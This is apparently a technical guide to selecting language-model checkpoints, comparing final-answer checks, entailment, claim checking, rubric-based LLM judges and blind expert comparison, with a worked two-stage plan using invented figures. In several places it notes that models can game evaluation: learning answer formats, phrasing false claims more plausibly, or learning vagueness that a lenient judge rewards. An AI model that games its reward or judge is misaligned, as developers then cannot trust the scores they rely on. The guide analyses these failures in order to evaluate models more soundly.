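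| Method | What it checks | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | The conclusion | A short reference conclusion | Passes a wrong explanation with the right conclusion |
| Entailment in both directions | Whether answer and reference imply each other | A reference answer and an inference model | Rejects correct answers that the reference doesn't cover |
| Claim checking | Each factual claim | Documents or web search | Misses bad reasoning between true claims |
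| LLM judge with a rubric | The points a good answer must make | A rubric for each question, preferably a reference too | Overrates fluent and thorough-looking answers |
| Blind comparison by experts | Which of two answers is better | People who know the subject | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree |

### Checking the final answer

If every answer ends in a number, a label or a "yes" or "no", software can extract that ending and compare it with the reference, though the extraction can cause errors of its own. In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extracted answers to maths problems with text patterns and counted any answer in the wrong format as incorrect. Under such a rule, a checkpoint can score higher by learning the format, so it helps to log failed extractions separately.

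An LLM judge can compare meanings instead. The prompt in *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) tells the judge to look only at the conclusion and to accept "Yes, because..." when the reference is "Yes". This removes the formatting problem but leaves the explanation unchecked. Both wrong heater explanations would pass because they begin with "No".

Final-answer accuracy sets only an upper limit on the share of answers with both a correct conclusion and a correct explanation. Suppose checkpoint A reaches the right conclusion on 80% of questions and explains 35% of those correctly, about the rate Camburu and colleagues found for their first e-SNLI model. Checkpoint B reaches the right conclusion on 76% and explains 45% of those correctly. A has the higher accuracy, but B gets both parts right on 34% of questions, compared with 28% for A.

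### Entailment in both directions

An inference model can test whether an answer and its reference imply each other, given the question. If the answer implies the reference, it contains everything the reference says. If the reference implies the answer, the answer adds nothing that the reference doesn't support. The two directions work like recall and precision, but for meaning instead of words. A strict score takes the lower of the two probabilities:

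$$E = \min\left(p(\text{answer} \Rightarrow \text{reference}),\; p(\text{reference} \Rightarrow \text{answer})\right).$$

This is too strict for most explanations. In the heater example, the correct paraphrase says the heater takes "under nine amps". That follows from the reference's 8.7 amps, but 8.7 doesn't follow from "under nine". An answer that adds a correct remark about the cable doesn't follow from the reference. If the reference explains white boats by heat and an answer explains them by fading paint, neither follows from the other.

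Contradiction is a better warning sign than missing entailment. The explanation with 3.7 amps contradicts the reference, while the paraphrase and the answer about fading don't. Counting contradictions also relies on what inference models did well in Chen and Eger's tests.

A checkpoint that writes longer answers can still be wrongly flagged for contradictions more often. Inference models usually work on short texts, so a developer would split a long answer into sentences and compare each one with the reference. If the model wrongly reports a contradiction for 2% of correct sentences, it flags about 10% of correct five-sentence answers and 18% of correct ten-sentence answers. The developer should therefore report contradictions per sentence as well as per answer.

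### Checking each claim against evidence

Claim checking compares an answer with a reliable source, so it doesn't need a reference answer. FActScore (2023) established the usual approach. A language model splits the answer into short factual claims, a checker looks each one up in the source, and the score is the share of claims that the source supports.

Later systems changed how they choose claims and find evidence. SAFE has a language model search the web for each claim, and VeriScore leaves out opinions and other statements that can't be checked. FIRE keeps searching until it can judge the claim. VeriFastScore searches sentence by sentence and uses one fine-tuned model to extract and check the claims together. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact skips the search when the model is already confident and uses longer passages when it isn't.

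*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to group related claims, search only when unsure, and reuse what it finds. The paper compares this model with the earlier systems on two datasets. The last two columns give the share of unsupported claims that each system marked as supported.

| System | Searches per answer | Wrongly passed, VeriFastScore data | Wrongly passed, FaStFact-Bench |
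|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 57% | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64% | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 55% | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 64% | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 69% | 42% |

FaStFact-Bench is the fairer test because people labelled its claims, and because EAVer was trained on examples from the other dataset. Even on FaStFact-Bench, the best systems marked more than a third of the unsupported claims as supported.

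A checker this imperfect can still rank checkpoints if it makes the same kinds of mistakes on all of them. Let $s$ be the true share of supported claims, $f$ the share of unsupported claims that the checker passes, and $g$ the share of supported claims that it rejects. The measured share is

$$\hat{s} = (1-g)\,s + f\,(1-s),$$

so the measured difference between two checkpoints is $(1-f-g)$ times the true one. With $f = 0.36$ and an assumed $g$ of 0.10, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 5.4 but keeps its direction. The danger is an error rate that changes during training. Suppose 80% of claims are supported at both checkpoints, but the later one writes its false claims more plausibly and $f$ rises to 0.46. Its measured score goes up by 2 points although nothing has improved.

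*DecMetrics* (2025) warns that a model may correct an error while splitting an answer into claims. If an answer gives a wrong birth date and the extracted claim gives the right one, the answer gets credit for a fact it got wrong. This may be rare with a good model. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original answer. Another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text.

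Splitting an explanation into claims can also remove its reasoning. In the earlier bearing example, "The pump failed because the bearing overheated" reverses cause and effect, but splitting it into "the pump failed" and "the bearing overheated" produces two true claims and a perfect score. The heater explanation that mentions the fridge also scores perfectly if the fridge does draw less. A developer can instruct the splitter to keep each causal link as a separate claim, but somebody still has to check that the claims support the conclusion. The score also ignores omissions, so an answer with only one safe claim gets 100%.

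Checking against evidence is still a real advance on comparing texts, as QAFactEval's 69% agreement with people on the WebGPT pairs showed.

### Judges with a rubric for each question

An LLM judge can check the reasoning as well as the facts if the prompt says what to look for. A rubric for the heater question might have four items:

- The current is about 8.7 amps (accept 8.5 to 9).
- The explanation compares the current with the fuse's 13-amp limit.
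- It concludes that the fuse won't blow.
- It contains no false statement that affects the conclusion.

The explanation with 3.7 amps fails the first item, and the one about the fridge fails the second. The correct paraphrase passes all four. If the developer accepts an answer only when every item passes, an answer with a wrong number is rejected even if it is fluent.

Writing rubrics for 200 technical questions takes expert time. For ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions, language models draft each rubric's list of points and merge duplicates. An expert then has to look for missing points, since the judge won't penalize an answer for omitting a point that isn't in the rubric.

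Detailed checklists make grading more consistent. In *ExpertLongBench* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash used checklists to grade expert-level writing, and their agreement was between 0.81 and 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy, because two models can agree and both be wrong.

### How reliable the judges are

LLM judges are most accurate when they have a correct answer to compare against. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge configurations on texts averaging over 9,000 tokens. The table averages their results for two of the tasks. In one, the judge reads a long chain of reasoning and decides whether its final answer is correct. In the other, it scores research reports and is counted as right if its scores put two reports in the same order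 as the experts did.

| What the judge receives besides the question and text | Final answer correct? | Research reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.9% | 54.8% |
| Rubric | 54.7% | 70.8% |
| Reference | 81.7% | 62.7% |
| Both | 78.4% | 70.3% |

The rubric helped the judges assess general quality but not correctness, for which they needed the reference answer. A developer choosing checkpoints by correctness should therefore give the judge the reference answer and use the rubric to specify which parts of it matter. These judges weren't asked whether the reasoning was sound, which is probably harder to assess. The best combination of model and prompt averaged 67% across all the tasks, and the overall mean was 56%. Most explanations are much shorter than these texts, and newer models may do better.

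Two smaller checks gave higher figures on narrower tasks. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports 94% accuracy for a judge of individual facts in long answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded answers to legal questions that had an official answer, and agreed with people 88% of the time. Nearly all its mistakes came from being too strict. It rejected 15% of the answers people accepted, often because they were correct but not specific enough, and passed only 3% of the answers people rejected. Such a judge is useful for finding errors, but it would penalize a checkpoint for writing briefly.

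Without a clear standard, judges tend to reward answers that look thorough. Chen and colleagues describe a question about how to simulate an electric field when a molecule's orientation is uncertain. A 12,000-token answer covered the software at length but included only a few sentences on the actual problem. The judge scored it 9.26, while people scored it 5.87.

The order of the answers can affect the verdict as much as their content. When Chen and colleagues swapped the two texts in each pair, the judges' verdicts contradicted each other on 11% to 79% of creative-writing pairs and 21% to 56% of clinical-review pairs, depending on the model. A developer can find these cases by running every comparison in both orders, and can then count them as ties.

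The wording of the judge model's task also changes the result. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested one judge model in two formats on the same kind of data. The model scored 37.1 when it rated each answer separately and 51.6 when it picked the best of several. Much of the gap probably comes from unusable output, which made up 47% of responses in the first format and 23% in the second. The developer should therefore choose the prompt using separate examples and keep it the same for every checkpoint.

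Expert-level mistakes are harder to catch. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), language models wrote legal judgments for a Polish qualifying exam. The examining committee found fundamental errors of legal reasoning in the professional-sounding prose, and another language model's grades differed substantially from the committee's.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found signs of the same limit in computer science. Their judge agreed with experts on 65% of comparisons when the questions were near the experts' own fields, and on 57% when the experts had written the questions about topics they knew intimately. With only 60 and 75 comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. On whether a source supported a claim, the judge agreed with experts about 70% to 75% of the time and was usually more lenient than they were.

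Using several judges doesn't reliably fix this, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 wrong verdicts that a decision model, a cheaper alternative to an LLM judge, had given with high confidence. In 73 of these cases, the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong one. The overlap is probably smaller for less confident errors, but in the study's main comparison, the three-judge median never beat the most accurate single grader.

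### Testing a judge with planted errors

A developer can test a judge on their own questions before trusting it. In *YESciEval*, D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) had language models answer scientific questions from paper abstracts, then deliberately damaged the answers. Subtle damage could mean adding a sentence from a related text, and extreme damage could mean adding a sentence of sports news. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge still gave the answers with sports news more than 4 out of 5 for correctness.

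Training the judge on ordinary grading examples made it even more generous, and further training on damaged answers alone made it too harsh. Training on a mixture of damaged and undamaged answers worked best, with the judge giving scores of around 1 for extreme damage and 3 for subtle damage. But the training had rewarded roughly those scores for the same kinds of damage. D'Souza and colleagues also used no human ratings, so the result doesn't show that the judge would catch mistakes a model makes naturally.

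To test a judge on technical explanations, the developer can take 50 reference answers, write one wrong near-copy and one correct paraphrase of each, and mix them together. The errors in the near-copies should be changed numbers, missing negations and reversed causes. A judge that passes many of the near-copies or rejects many of the paraphrases has the same weakness as ROUGE. Adding 50 real answers that an expert has marked is also worthwhile, because they contain the errors the checkpoints actually make.

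### Blind comparison by experts

Experts can notice errors that no rubric covers. In a blind comparison, they see two answers to the same question in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced each. To test correctness, it is better to ask them which answer contains the more serious error before asking which is better overall. Hwang and colleagues found that experts gave different weight to relevance, coverage and citations, so an overall preference may not show why they chose an answer.

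The experts earned an average of $31 an hour and took 45 to 50 minutes to compare three long research reports. Two experts agreed on only 55% of pairs when a tie from one and a preference from the other counted as a disagreement. Agreement rose to 83% when such cases received half credit. The rule for counting ties therefore needs to be set before grading starts.

Agreement also fell when the systems were close in quality. Neighboring checkpoints are an extreme case, so ties should be common. If experts can't tell two checkpoints apart, the choice between them probably matters little to users either.

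### How recent projects choose checkpoints

Several projects select checkpoints by testing the task directly. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* used success on 3,000 development questions, and Kaur and colleagues used a judge's win rates. *InfoMem* (2026), which trains models to work through long documents, checks accuracy every two training steps and chooses the earlier checkpoint when scores tie.

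In *PragReST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to understand implied meaning, such as a hint or an indirect request. They first fine-tuned each model on worked answers, then used reinforcement learning and saved a checkpoint at every step. They scored each checkpoint on the same 600 or so generated questions, after removing any that appeared in the reinforcement learning data. They selected the checkpoint with the most correct answers and broke ties by choosing the later one, because it had more training.

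The judge was the model before any of this training. It compared the checkpoint's final answer with the reference and replied "yes" or "no". An answer counted as correct if the probability of "yes" exceeded that of "no" by more than 0.8. On 100 examples that two of the researchers had labelled, the judge was right 80 times, and 22% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

Park and colleagues state that the same judge also supplied the training reward. Using new questions prevents a checkpoint from winning by memorizing answers, but the judge can still make the same mistakes when it grades them. If it accepts vague answers, for example, reinforcement learning can teach the model to be vague, and the selection rule will then favor the checkpoint that learned this best. Final tests on other benchmarks make it unlikely that the model learned only to score well with the judge. On the three benchmarks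 with fixed correct answers, the selected 8- and 14-billion-parameter models beat the originals by more than 5 points on average. This suggests that the training as a whole helped, but it doesn't show that the judge picked the best checkpoint. It would be safer to select with a separate judge, particularly one that is given the reference answer and has passed the planted-error test.

Nguyen and colleagues choose a checkpoint without a validation set by reusing the rewards from training. They take the questions the model was least certain how to answer in the last 100 steps, and keep the checkpoint with the highest average reward on those questions. For models trained on grade-school maths, this checkpoint beat the last one in 8 of 12 comparisons, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. Ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers produces no such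 rewards, so a developer would first have to grade the model's answers to training questions.

Paritok-4B is an example from text compression, not question answering. It deletes what a coding agent doesn't need from the long files and program output that the agent repeatedly sends to a large model. Shi and Chen (*Paritok-4B*, 2026) trained it to imitate a larger model's deletions and compared the last five checkpoints on 100 file segments. In the table, chrF measures how many character sequences the checkpoint's output shares with the larger model's version. Drop recall is the share of the segments the larger model deleted entirely that the checkpoint also deleted.

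| Training step | chrF | Drop recall | Output length (% of input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 30.1 | 0.29 | 23.3 |
| 2,000 (released) | 34.2 | 0.24 | 23.6 |
| 2,200 | 33.2 | 0.32 | 22.1 |
| 2,400 | 34.4 | 0.24 | 23.1 |
| 2,538 (final) | **34.8** | 0.20 | 25.0 |

The final checkpoint matched the reference text best, but it was the worst at deleting useless segments and compressed the least. In one diagnostic workload, it also shortened the most protected material more than it shortened less important material. A rule based on chrF would have selected this checkpoint, but Shi and Chen released step 2,000 because it was the only one to pass all four of their tests on real workloads.

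These results aren't enough to choose between the checkpoints. The larger model deleted 41 of the 100 segments, so a drop recall of 0.24 means 10 of those segments and 0.20 means 8. Shi and Chen call steps 2,000 to 2,400 nearly equivalent and note that step 2,200 is slightly ahead on the overall scores. There were also only four workload tests. The case is still a good example of a reference score and a practical test favoring different checkpoints.

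### A two-stage plan

Direct tests take more resources than similarity scores, so a developer can use the scores to shortlist checkpoints and run the direct tests only on those. For example, if a run has 12 checkpoints, saved every 200 steps up to step 2,400, the developer could score all 12 and directly test only the highest-scoring ones.

**In stage 1, the developer discards the clearly broken checkpoints.** Every checkpoint answers the same 200 validation questions. The developer has decided in advance to discard a checkpoint if its ROUGE-L is more than 0.03 below the best, or if more than 5% of its answers are cut off at the maximum length. The checkpoints from steps 200, 400 and 600 fail on ROUGE-L, and the one from step 2,000 has too many cut-off answers.

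The scores are reasonable for comparing whole systems. In *CUS-QA* (2025), BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with human judgements of whole systems on text questions, but were less reliable for single answers.

Eight checkpoints remain, with ROUGE-L scores too close to rank them reliably. The developer therefore keeps the last one (step 2,400), the highest-scoring one (step 1,600), and two from earlier in training (steps 800 and 1,200). It is important to include the last checkpoint because Chang and colleagues found it hard to beat.

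Stage 2 tests correctness. An LLM judge uses the references and rubrics to grade 200 answers from each of the four checkpoints. The results here are invented.

| Step | ROUGE-L | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.25 | 118 (59.0%) |
| 1,200 | 0.26 | 131 (65.5%) |
| 1,600 | 0.27 | 127 (63.5%) |
| 2,400 | 0.26 | 139 (69.5%) |

If two checkpoints get different verdicts on 24% of 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 7 points. Step 2,400 is clearly better than step 800, but its 4-point lead over step 1,200 could be chance. Separating two similar checkpoints takes many more than 200 answers, although 200 are enough for a stable average. In *LongWeave* (2025), one model's total score on a long-text benchmark varied by no more than 0.15 points beyond 100 samples.

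The experts compare the checkpoints from steps 2,400 and 1,200 blind on 50 new questions, since both may have done well on the first 200 partly by luck. Xu and colleagues' experts needed 15 to 30 minutes per comparison. At that rate, the 50 comparisons take 12.5 to 25 hours and cost about $390 to $780 at $31 an hour.

Suppose the experts prefer step 2,400 on 28 questions and step 1,200 on 14, with 8 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the developer keeps step 2,400. Fifty questions may not give a result this clear, even when one checkpoint is better. If it gives the better answer 60% of the time and there are no ties, it will lead after 50 questions in about 90% of trials, but by a statistically significant margin in only 24%. When the result is unclear, the developer applies the tie rule from the selection procedure. The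 experts' notes are useful either way, because a dangerous error in three answers may matter more than the count of wins.

**Testing the checkpoints excluded in stage 1.** The plan assumes that none of the eight checkpoints excluded before judging was better than the winner. To test this, the developer can pick three of them at random and have the judge grade their answers to the same 200 questions. If one of the eight was better, the sample has a 38% chance of including it. If two were, the chance of including at least one is 64%. A single run is a weak test, but repeating the check over several runs will show whether the ROUGE-L rule often discards good checkpoints.

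If judging is cheap, grading all 12 checkpoints is simpler, though it takes 2,400 judgements instead of 800. Using ROUGE-L to narrow the 12 to four first saves more when each answer needs its own evidence. At FActScore's rate of 35.9 searches per answer, checking all 12 would take about 86,000 searches, compared with 29,000 for four. EAVer would need about 7,500 for all 12, so a developer using it might not need the ROUGE-L stage.
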